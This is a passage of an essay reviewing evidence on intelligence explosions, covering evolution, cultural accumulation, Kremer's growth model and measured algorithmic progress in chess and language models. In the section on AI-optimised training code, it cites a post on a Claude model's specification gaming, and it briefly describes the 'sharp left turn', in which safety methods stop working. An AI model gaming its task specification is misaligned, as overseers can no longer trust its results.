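He also argues that if intelligence had diminishing returns, other species should have nearly caught up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is far ahead of the rest. By the same logic, chimpanzees should have developed a simple language during the long time human ancestors took to evolve complex grammar. But chimpanzees may have gained less from talking, so selection may not have favored language in them. Human ancestors also had close rivals, including Neanderthals, whose brains were about as large as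 those of modern humans. If modern humans drove them to extinction, the lack of a close competitor today is weak evidence about returns.

A more serious objection is that selection for intelligence may have become stronger. Competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does, so a larger share of selection may have acted on human brains. Steady progress would then have required increasing effort. In the growth model from the previous section, *E* would have risen while *A* kept growing at the same rate, which requires a negative *p*, meaning that improvements would have been getting harder to find.

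Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains probably became stronger, but argues that the mathematics of how mutations spread limits how far the advantage of each improvement can have fallen. If the typical advantage had fallen from 3% to 0.03%, each new mutation would have had only a 0.06% chance of spreading through the population. A successful one would have needed about 87,500 generations, or 2.2 million years, to spread through a population of 500,000. Since human brains did evolve, he concludes that individual improvements must have kept bringing substantial benefits.

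This argument has two weaknesses. The first, which Yudkowsky acknowledges, is sexual selection. If everyone prefers the cleverest available mate, a slight gain in intelligence can bring many more offspring. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem gets no such advantage from being slightly better than its rivals.

The other weakness is that his calculation treats mutations one at a time. Hledík and colleagues show that selection can change a trait greatly by making thousands of gene variants slightly more or less common. None of them has to spread to the whole population, so each can have a tiny effect. The evidence from human ancestors therefore counts against a sudden, steep rise in difficulty but is compatible with a gradual one.

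### The computing cost of evolution

Even if the last steps to human intelligence were easy, the whole search may have been enormous. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated its size in a 2020 draft report on AI forecasting. Her measure was the total computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared.

She used round figures of 10^21 animals alive at any time and 10^4 FLOP per second for each. The FLOP figure is low because most of these animals were tiny, like nematode worms. The search lasted about a billion years, or somewhat more than 10^16 seconds. Multiplying the three powers of ten gives 10^41 FLOP.

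A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 3 million billion years to do this much computing. Cotra's estimate for one human brain from birth to adulthood is about 10^24 FLOP, smaller by a factor of 10^17. Current hardware would be far too slow to repeat the evolutionary search, but AI developers would need much less computing if they only had to match what a brain does while it learns. Cotra gave the evolution estimate 10% of the weight in her forecast.

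Yudkowsky criticised such estimates in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, arguing that the computing evolution used has little bearing on what engineers need, because engineers work in a completely different way from evolution. Small animals did most of the 10^41 FLOP while looking for food or avoiding danger. Selection acted only on how many offspring a worm left, however much computing it did in its life.

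The estimate could also be too low for the computing needed to repeat evolution. In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that it counts nervous systems but not their environment. A simulation would also have to compute the weather, food and predators that animals evolved with. Depending on the detail needed, simulating the environment could take more computing than simulating the brains.

Human ancestors account for very little of the total. If 100,000 of them were alive at any given time during the past two million years, and each brain performed 10^15 FLOP per second, they did about 6 × 10^33 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Cotra's figure. This small share fits Yudkowsky's view that the last stage was relatively easy, but that stage began with an ape's brain, which had already taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve.

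### Observers and hard steps

Evolution on Earth may also have been lucky. Even if intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a trillion, its members will find that it evolved on theirs, so they cannot infer from this that evolution usually produces intelligence. At those odds, evolution would on average have to run on a trillion planets to produce intelligence once, and Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would be much too low.

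Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* examines this problem. Yudkowsky explains one of its results with a large crowd of lockpickers. Each has five hours to open five locks in order, and each lock takes longer than five hours on average. A few get lucky and open all five.

Suppose the time needed for each lock is random, and past failures don't make success more likely. About one person in 400 million finishes if each lock takes 100 hours on average, and about one in 5,800 if each takes ten. Yet in both groups, the people who finish spend about 50 minutes on each lock on average, with a similar amount of time left at the end. Their times don't show whether a lock was very hard or moderately hard, because anyone who spent much longer on either did not finish.

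The same reasoning limits which steps in evolution could have been the hardest. Suppose Earth supports life for about 5 billion years and intelligence requires five very unlikely "hard steps". On planets where all five happen, each should take about 800 million years on average. The chance that a given hard step takes less than 5 million years is about 0.5%, so the change from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is unlikely to have been one. The chance that it takes less than 50 million years, roughly the time Yudkowsky allows for mouse-like ancestors to evolve into humans, is about 5%. The origin of life and the first complex cells are better candidates.

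This result depends on assumptions about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that a theory becomes more probable if it predicts more observers. On that view, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution would produce more observers. The lockpicker result also doesn't show how many hard steps there were, and a step that was not extremely unlikely may still have been difficult.

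Observer selection affects the evidence from crows and octopuses less than the evidence from human evolution, because humans could have existed even if neither animal had become intelligent. Their intelligence suggests that after animals had nervous systems, evolution could produce considerable intelligence more than once. But it doesn't show how easily life or the first nervous systems arose, or how easily evolution could produce human intelligence.

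### Evolution and engineering

A step that is hard for evolution can be easy for an engineer. *Evolutions Are Stupid* counts only three cases in which evolution has produced a freely rotating wheel. One is part of ATP synthase, a molecule that cells use to make their fuel. Wheels work well, but half a wheel is usually useless, and an animal would have difficulty growing a wheel from living tissue and supplying it with blood. An engineer can design the complete wheel before any part of it works.

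Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should find each stage of building intelligence no harder than evolution did, although evolution has a long head start. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the level of *Homo sapiens*, because evolution covered the second stage much faster than the first. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structures, so he thinks anyone who could build the older parts should be able to add the rest.

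Although the wheel shows that some things that are hard for evolution are easy for engineers, engineers still can't do everything evolution has done. For example, nobody can build a butterfly-sized machine that makes copies of itself, as butterflies do. Evolution also had billions of years, enormous numbers of animals and a real world in which to test them. Engineers could use the same method in principle, but it might take more resources than they have.

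A sceptical LessWrong post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, similarly argues that aircraft still cannot manoeuvre as well as birds and insects, and that real discoveries depend on luck whether a person or evolution makes them. One reader replied that comparing an eagle's lifting power with a Boeing 747's is unfair, because small bodies are stronger for their weight. The author also asked why no program had learned chess from the rules alone. A later commenter replied that one now had, by playing against itself.

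A game-playing program gets a clear result after every game, while evolution needs at least a generation to test a change to a brain. Engineers have the greatest advantage over evolution when they can test ideas this quickly. They also don't have to follow evolution's path. Chess programs beat the best human players without first acquiring the abilities of a mouse or an ape, so the short time between apes and humans is weak evidence about how long the corresponding improvement will take in AI.

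## Culture as improvement without new brains

Human brains have been about the same size for 300,000 years, if Villmoare and Grabowski are right. In that time, people have gone from hunting and gathering with stone tools to growing crops, predicting eclipses and walking on the Moon. This is the best biological evidence against the claim that a system can improve only as fast as its hardware.

The usual explanation is culture. People still lose what they have learned when they die, but they can teach others first, and each generation can add to what it was taught. How much this weakens the hardware argument depends on why abilities grew and the extent to which hardware stayed the same, since there are now thousands of times as many human brains.

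### Knowledge that builds up

Rats, pigeons, octopuses and chimpanzees have local habits that they learn from one another. Human culture is also cumulative, meaning it contains things no single person could invent in a lifetime. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) counts a simulated species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain, learning alone, would have less than a 0.1% chance of matching the group's average knowledge.

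Psychologists have tried to reproduce the process in the laboratory. In 2008 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen had people make paper planes in chains, with newcomers watching earlier members at work. Planes made later in a chain flew further. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked groups of 2 to 16 people to design arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game. Larger groups lost less of their skill and improved their designs more often.

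*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes another paper-plane experiment, which found the opposite effect of group size. Planes improved along the chain when each person learned from one predecessor, but not when each had two or four. People with more predecessors saw better planes, but may have had too much to remember. The chains that improved did about as well as people who practised alone, so some of the progress in such experiments may come from trial and error.

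Archaeology covers much longer periods, and progress was extremely slow for most of them. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* notes that modern humans had existed for about 190,000 years before farming, metalworking, writing and cities began to appear. A modern brain was therefore not enough to produce rapid progress.

One possible reason is that there were too few people. *On the antiquity of language* suggests that Neanderthals had simpler tools partly because their population in Europe was only about a tenth that of the modern humans who replaced them. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. With 250 times as many people, Hawaii had only about five and a half times as many kinds of tool.

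### The dispute over Tasmania

If culture depends on population size, a group that becomes small and isolated should lose skills. Tasmania is the best-known possible case. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its people later stopped making bone tools. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that there were too few Tasmanians to maintain difficult skills.

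In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger population is more likely to include a very good one. The expected change in the highest skill level per generation is

−*α* + *β* × (0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far the most common result falls short of the original, and *β* measures how much the copies vary. If *α* is 8.6 and *β* is 1, the top skill rises by 0.49 per generation among 5,000 people and falls by 0.42 among 2,000. Those are Henrich's estimates of the population before and after Tasmania's isolation. Nobody's brain has to change for the skill to decline.

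The result depends on how often someone makes an exceptionally good copy. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* replaced Henrich's distribution of skill with a normal distribution (a bell curve) and found a weaker version of the same effect. A fall from 5,000 learners to 2,000 lowers the expected quality of the best copy by about 0.7 standard deviations in Henrich's version and by about 0.25 with a normal distribution.

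Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population size matters much less if models use Herbert Simon's definition of complexity, which emphasises how a thing's parts interact. They add that the available evidence cannot show which definition is right. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* cites another objection from anthropologist Dwight Read, who pointed to small populations with highly complex technology.

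The Tasmanian record is also in doubt. The paper-plane study cites a review that found that the lost bone tools were simple and that Tasmanians kept making more complex things, including clothes and canoes. The overall complexity of their technology may not have fallen.

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer case. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the people who knew how to make kayaks and bows. The survivors went without both for decades and relearned how to make them after Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in the 1860s. Contact between groups can matter as much as population size. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* found in simulations of Central African hunter-gatherers that exchange between camps could preserve complex culture even where there were few people.

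Specialisation may make isolation more dangerous, because each skill then depends on fewer people. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* suggests this as one reason the Norse settlement in Greenland, which had at most several thousand people, disappeared in the fifteenth century after losing touch with other Norse populations. The less specialised Inuit survived, but the two groups also differed in many other ways.

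### Population growth and invention

More people may produce more inventions, and inventions such as farming can feed more people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this loop. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use the result, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. Population in turn grows until people are back at a fixed level of income. Together these assumptions give

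d*p*/d*t* = *c* × *p*²,

where *p* is population and *c* is a constant. This is the same equation as the case in the earlier growth table that reaches infinity at time 10, so each doubling takes half as long as the last.

Kremer compared the model with estimates of world population over a million years, some of which appear below. Each growth rate is the yearly average from that date to the next date in his full series.

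| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

Growth clearly sped up, but less regularly than the model predicts. The world had 24 times as many people in AD 1 as in 4000 BC, yet its population was growing more slowly. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve and calculated that population would become infinite in November 2026. Instead, growth peaked in the 1960s and then slowed. Kremer explains the slowdown by adding to the model an assumption that people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

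The early population figures are very uncertain. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer relied on estimates by Edward Deevey, who assumed a population density for each stage of technology, so they are not independent evidence that technology and population grew together. In a 2020 essay, the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data are too unreliable to support a steady acceleration, and that a few separate jumps might also explain them.

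Hanson (2000) had already modelled long-run growth as three exponential periods, dominated by hunting, farming and industry, with growth far faster in each than in the one before. His series used many of the same population estimates as Kremer's, so it has the same weaknesses. Both accounts describe the same acceleration, but in Hanson's the growth rate jumps from one period to the next instead of rising steadily.

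Kremer also tested the model on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa, which had begun with the most people, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, while the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This fits the model, but there are only five cases, and the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate.

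The most important part of Kremer's model for the hardware argument is that technology speeds up because it supports more people, and therefore more brains. If population stayed fixed, technology in the basic model would grow exponentially, with no explosion. In a more general version by the economist Charles Jones, technology can grow more slowly than exponentially, and its growth rate then falls over time unless population keeps rising.

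### Culture and larger brains

Culture may also help explain why human brains grew. According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains evolved mainly to store and use knowledge that an animal works out alone or learns from others. When a group has a lot of useful knowledge, selection favours members who can store more of it. Larger brains then allow the group's knowledge to grow further.

Muthukrishna and colleagues tested this in a simulation that starts with 50 groups of ten individuals, all of whom learn alone. An individual with a brain of size *b* and no knowledge dies before reproducing with probability *b*²/10,000, so a brain of size 100 with no knowledge is always fatal. Knowledge lowers this risk, but an individual's knowledge cannot exceed the size of its brain.

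In the simulations, the young learn once, either alone or from their parent, and may learn again, alone or from other adults. Their genes affect how often they copy and how well they choose whom to copy. Each simulation ran for 200,000 generations, which would be five to six million years for humans.

Most simulations produced animals that learned mainly alone. Runaway growth of brains and knowledge depended above all on accurate copying. Copying had to be almost perfect in simulations that began with solo learners, but a fidelity above 85% could be enough in those that began with social learners. Small losses compound over generations, so if each generation keeps 85% of what the last one knew and adds nothing, only about 20% remains after ten generations, compared with about 90% if each keeps 99%.

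The ancestors also had to be fairly good at learning alone, because somebody has to discover things before others can copy them. But if they were too good at it, copying offered no advantage. Knowledge also had to improve survival enough to offset the disadvantages of a large brain, as it might where a little skill gives access to a lot of food.

Finally, the most knowledgeable individuals could have only slightly more offspring than the rest. When they had far more, the population quickly evolved large brains for solo learning and lost the variation it needed to become a species of social learners. Many of these populations went extinct.

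Some of the simulation's results resemble data from real animals. Among simulated species that relied on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.42 among the others. In real primates it is about 0.48 to 0.61. But the model assumes that larger brains can hold more knowledge, so it cannot show that they do. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* (Markov and Markov, 2020) also reports runaway coevolution in simulations, most often when some learned behaviours helped the individual and others helped the group.

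If the hypothesis is right, human evolution included a feedback loop between hardware and software. The loop was slow because every change to the brain still had to come through natural selection. Muthukrishna and colleagues expect knowledge to keep growing even after difficult births stop brains from getting larger, because people can specialise, go to school and spend longer learning. If so, human ability would keep growing too.

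### Chollet and civilisation as the self-improver

Chollet accepts that culture made people more capable, and takes this as evidence against an intelligence explosion. In his 2017 essay, he argues that a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have learned a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. In his view, a better brain would have been of little use without a richer environment, and the same is true today because most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions.

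In Chollet's view, civilisation is already improving itself, and AI will become one more part of it. He describes civilisation's progress as linear. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He argues that when one part of a large system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly.

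In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky argues that the same reasoning would wrongly rule out humans becoming far more capable than chimpanzees, since a chimpanzee also depends on its environment and its abilities are also part of a larger system. Chollet points out that children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to vision, which develops badly in an animal that grows up in the dark. Light and company were always present while brains evolved, so neither case shows how much a mind could do without them.

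Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, as a counterexample to the power of accumulated culture. In three days it surpassed what people had learned about the game over many centuries. But every game of Go has a clear winner, and most science has no such quick and reliable test.

Yudkowsky also doubts that large groups of people think very efficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who discussed their moves online with the help of four strong young players. People can exchange ideas only through slow speech and writing, and every newborn has to learn from scratch. Yudkowsky sees no reason why an AI would have the same handicaps.

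The disagreement about linear progress is partly about measurement, as it was with chess ratings. Yudkowsky points to world economic output, which has grown exponentially, but he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames badly run institutions. If progress stays steady while the number of scientists rises, each scientist is contributing less, which would be evidence of diminishing returns. AI could still make a difference, because a million AI researchers would greatly increase the number of scientists.

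### Pope and the gain that cannot recur

Pope accepts that culture produced a sudden rise in human abilities, but denies that we should expect AI to repeat it. He is responding to the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly improve across many fields while the methods that kept it safe stop working. Supporters of the idea often cite the rise of humans as a precedent.

Pope estimates how much faster improvement became when people began to pass on learning that had previously died with them. He counts 1.2 billion updates per brain in a generation, compared with a single update by selection. If culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of the brain's updates, 120,000 survive, so he puts culture at about 100,000 times the speed of genetic evolution.

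A brain update and a round of selection are very different, so the figure means little by itself. Another estimate uses the amount of information people hear. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues found that 17 languages all conveyed about 39 bits per second. Someone who listens for three hours a day over 20 years receives about 3 billion bits. Most of this is repetition or old knowledge, but if one bit in a million were new and useful, culture would gain 3,000 bits per generation. That is five times the 600-bit limit that Hledík and colleagues calculated for selection in a population of 10,000. Pope's exact number is doubtful, but culture could easily have gained useful information faster than genes did.

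He argues that AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. They put most of their computing into one large training run, instead of training billions of small models and deleting them. Reusing the computing from earlier models would also add little, because each new model uses so much more. If every model used ten times as much as the last, all earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest.

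One objection is that passing on knowledge did not begin with humans. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. If better imitation and teaching would have been so useful, it is strange that evolution did not improve them much sooner. Perhaps humans made a specific discovery, such as a more flexible kind of language, that suddenly made imitation and teaching much more useful. If so, Pope's comparison of learning rates could not rule out a similar discovery in AI.

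The timing is also hard to explain by cultural transmission alone. People taught one another for tens of thousands of years before they took up farming, and the large rise in growth came after that. There may be further thresholds after cultural transmission, such as a large enough population, writing or the scientific method.

AI may also be losing much of what it learns. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a good method it finds in one conversation is not available in the next unless someone has saved it or used it in training. Better ways to keep such discoveries could bring a gain like the one from culture, though probably not one of 100,000 times.

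Zvi Mowshowitz's *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* compares AI systems that do AI research to people who work out how to teach other people. Mowshowitz adds that if civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, we would expect slower progress from AI, so the speed of human history must count as some evidence. Pope answers that evidence from one case applies to another only if the same cause is at work in both.

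Pope thinks fast progress in AI could come from AI systems that contribute to AI research or gather their own training data, but he expects a smaller jump than the one from genes to culture. His argument gives good reason not to predict the size of an AI's gains from the size of the human leap, but weaker reason to think that no large gains remain.

### Many minds and one-time gains

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that earlier intelligence explosions created new kinds of social intelligence, and that the individual mind was never the important unit. In this account, primates formed larger groups, language let knowledge build up, and writing and law allowed institutions to plan beyond any one person's lifetime. One example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the whole economy.

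They expect AI to develop in the same way, through societies of people and AI systems. They also report that some AI models reason more accurately by simulating an argument between several points of view. This improvement comes from how the reasoning is organised, so the same chips can produce better answers.

They say that none of the earlier explosions was an upgrade to individual brains, but the brains of human ancestors more than tripled in size. In Muthukrishna and colleagues' model, that growth and culture drive each other. They also attribute primate intelligence to group size rather than difficult habitats, but primate brain size is also associated with diet and range. Even if intelligence is social, as they argue, a software-driven explosion would be no less likely, since copies of an AI can form a society too.

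Hanson also thinks humans pulled ahead of other primates mainly because they could pass on inventions. He expects AI to progress in the same way, through many competing developers who learn from one another, with no single system far ahead.

Communication may have been a gain that can happen only once, since a species that can already talk about anything cannot gain that ability again. Copying accuracy also has a limit, because nobody can pass on more than 100% of what they know. If communication and copying explain most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, then a slightly better brain produced a huge difference in ability only because it crossed a threshold. An AI trained on human writing starts past that threshold, so making it slightly better might have a much smaller effect.

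But communication kept improving after people could speak. Writing let people learn from those who had died, printing made copies cheap, and computer networks delivered them almost instantly. Each was a single invention, but together they increased the speed and reach of communication many times over. Copying a model's trained weights goes further, but developers already do this, so part of that gain has also already happened.

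### How much hardware stayed the same

Each person's brain stayed roughly the same, but the number of people grew. By Kremer's figures, world population rose from 1 million in 300,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990, giving humanity as a whole over 5,000 times as much brain hardware. Culture helped to support this growth by producing more food, much as a company might use the profits from better software to buy more computers. The history of civilisation is therefore a poor model of a software-only intelligence explosion.

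However, extra brains cannot explain what a single person can now do. A ten-year-old can multiply 47 by 36 in a minute using Arabic numerals and a method she learned at school. The same calculation is much harder in Roman numerals, so a better notation and procedure raise her ability without adding neurons. Average IQ scores also rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. Better schooling probably explains part of the rise, though better nutrition may have improved the brain's hardware too.

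These gains show that human brains had been performing far below their limit. They provide less evidence about a system that rewrites its own learning algorithm, because the rules by which synapses change stayed much the same. Culture gave people better things to learn, better ways to teach them, and better methods of discovery, such as controlled experiments. Children still need years to learn to read, and people training to be scientists now spend longer in education than their predecessors did.

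Culture was also slow. It took about 10,000 years to get from the first farms to computers, even with millions and later billions of people at work. An AI could avoid some of the delays, such as teaching each new generation from scratch. Other delays did not depend on how fast anyone could think or learn. For example, a farmer who wanted to compare two kinds of wheat had to wait for the harvest.

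## How much better software can do on the same computers

The hardware argument works only if better software would achieve little on the hardware an AI already has. We can test this directly by running new programs on old computers. Animals and human history cannot provide such a test, because nobody can install a new learning algorithm in an old brain.

### New chess programs on old computers

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the chess program Stockfish 8 a rating of 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions. With only as much computing power as a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a processor from 1997, the program still reaches about 3,000. That year, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. The post estimates that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov on a 100-megahertz 486, a processor already on sale in 1994.

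A home computer could therefore have played at Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue beat him, if anyone had known how to write the program. The post estimates that hardware was about ten years ahead of software in chess, equivalent to a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

Matches between old and new programs suggest a similar gain. In the forum thread *Computer Chess Progress*, a contributor who had compared Stockfish 7 with the older Ruffian 1.0.5 claimed that software alone had added 750 Elo points in 20 years. A lead of that size gives the stronger program odds of about 75 to 1. Another contributor objected that a modern program might slow down more than an old one on an old processor, and that some modern search methods might help only when the computer can examine at least 100,000 positions per move.

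A full set of ratings for old and new programs on one machine would settle this, but *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* looked for one and found none. The rating list it searched has Stockfish 14 at 3,745 on a modern processor, but the rating for Fritz 5.32, a program from 1997, comes from a much older machine. Two forum members in *The future of computer chess* make claims without giving measurements. One says that Stockfish would crush the best programs of 2005 on 2005 hardware even if those programs had 1,000 times as long to think, and the other attributes some of the progress to larger memories.

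These comparisons hold constant the hardware that programs play on, but not the hardware used to develop them. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes in thousands of games on volunteers' computers. A programmer in 1994 could have run the finished program, but she would have had far less computing power to find out which changes worked.

Other fields also show large gains from software. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) cites a 2013 review by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much to progress as better hardware. She considered these figures optimistic, because people are more likely to measure progress in fields where it is fast.

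### Algorithmic progress in language models

OpenAI trained its language model gpt-oss-20b in 2025 with about as much compute as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, calculates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed for a given score on this exam fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year. But this is only one exam, and OpenAI may have trained the newer model partly on the output of larger ones.

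This fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance is the usual measure of algorithmic progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it from 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. Few models had taken the same tests, so they first fitted a single scale for the ability of models and the difficulty of tests. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then assumed that

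*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*,

where *C* is a model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much ability rises with compute and *b* is the quality of its software.

Ho and colleagues estimated *k* by comparing models of different sizes within Meta's LLaMA families. Models in the same family share the same algorithms and data, so differences in ability should come from compute. On average, *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer would have needed e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much compute, to get the same improvement from compute alone. Their central estimate is therefore that algorithms became about six times more efficient each year.

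The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on *k*, which they could measure in only three families of four models each.

| Family used to measure *k* | *k* | Efficiency gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

If compute raises ability only a little, better software must account for more of the progress, so a low *k* gives a high rate. Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure least but found no strong reason to exclude it. The range runs from 1, which means no algorithmic progress, to 50, which is extremely fast.

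On the central estimate, better software would have raised ability by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute had stayed the same, compared with 0.55 units for leading models whose compute was growing. Ho and colleagues also give a formula that converts ability into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By that formula, a gain of 0.3 units a year would triple this length each year. Because *k* is uncertain, the gain could multiply it by anything from 1.4 to 6 each year.

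### Catching up with the best models

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found much faster progress using a different measure. It estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach a certain level of ability falls once a developer has trained a model at that level. For each of several levels on an index that averages ten tests, it fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute.

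The median result was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold. Results for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold per year, and some were based on only two or three record-setting models. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

Matching an existing model is easier than building a better one. Developers who are catching up know that the goal is possible and may have some idea how to reach it. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress, which is one reason they found a lower rate.

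In the comments on MIRI's post, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who also worked on Ho's paper, criticised the higher estimate. He said newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, also need more compute to run, and the estimate counts only training compute. He first thought that two models that used unusually large amounts of compute had produced the result, but the author removed both and still got a median of 16 and a weighted average of 44. Shah accepted this and agreed that catch-up progress was much faster than the older estimate of three times a year. His forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a roughly 13-fold fall.

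Ho's lower rate is more relevant to the hardware argument. Catch-up progress shows that the first model to reach a given level used much more compute than necessary. But catch-up can rely on distillation, which requires a more capable teacher and so cannot by itself produce a model better than the best current one. After comparing the published estimates, Epoch AI guesses that software becomes about ten times more efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times.

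### Faster training code

AI systems can now do some of this optimisation. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. *The Research Loop*, a summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

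Anthropic reported these results about its own models. The results also measure running speed rather than intelligence, since the small AI model is no cleverer when its training finishes sooner. How much faster a program can become depends on how inefficient it was at the start, so a 52-fold gain on one program is weak evidence of the gain possible on another.

On code that others have already optimised heavily, the gains can be small. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image-recognition program as quickly as possible. Anthropic's later model Claude Fable cut the record by 7.6%, from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, and two other recent models found no improvement. AI companies have strong financial reasons to make their main training programs efficient, so those programs may offer less room for improvement than Anthropic's test does. Faster code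 would still let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates come from years when AI companies were using more and more compute. If better algorithms need more hardware to show their full benefit, some of the measured progress would disappear once hardware stopped growing.

An earlier paper by Ho estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models and removed improvements one at a time to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern model 21.7 times as efficient as one from before 2017, but the measured figure was only 7.9.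 Even after they added rough estimates from other papers for improvements they had not tested, the total efficiency gain was less than 100-fold.

They found the missing progress by comparing two designs at different scales. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which read a text one piece at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which can compare all the pieces of a passage at once. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly low level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

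Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the much larger amounts of compute that developers used in 2023. They estimated that switching to transformers cut the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between model size and training data cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by a factor of 2.6. Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360. The first two depend on the amount of compute used, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a small developer using 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to ten years of better hardware.

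A developer can therefore appear to make rapid algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year, using the same improved design each time. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, its advantage over an LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, because that advantage increases with scale. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the company would make no progress, because its advantage would stay at a factor of two.

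Epoch AI, responding to an earlier version of the paper, agreed that scale probably matters but questioned the extrapolation. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, while the 2023 estimate is for about 10^22. If the advantage grows as a power of compute, an error of just 0.1 in the exponent changes the final figure by a factor of about three over that range. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as transformers, so LSTMs might scale better than these results suggest.

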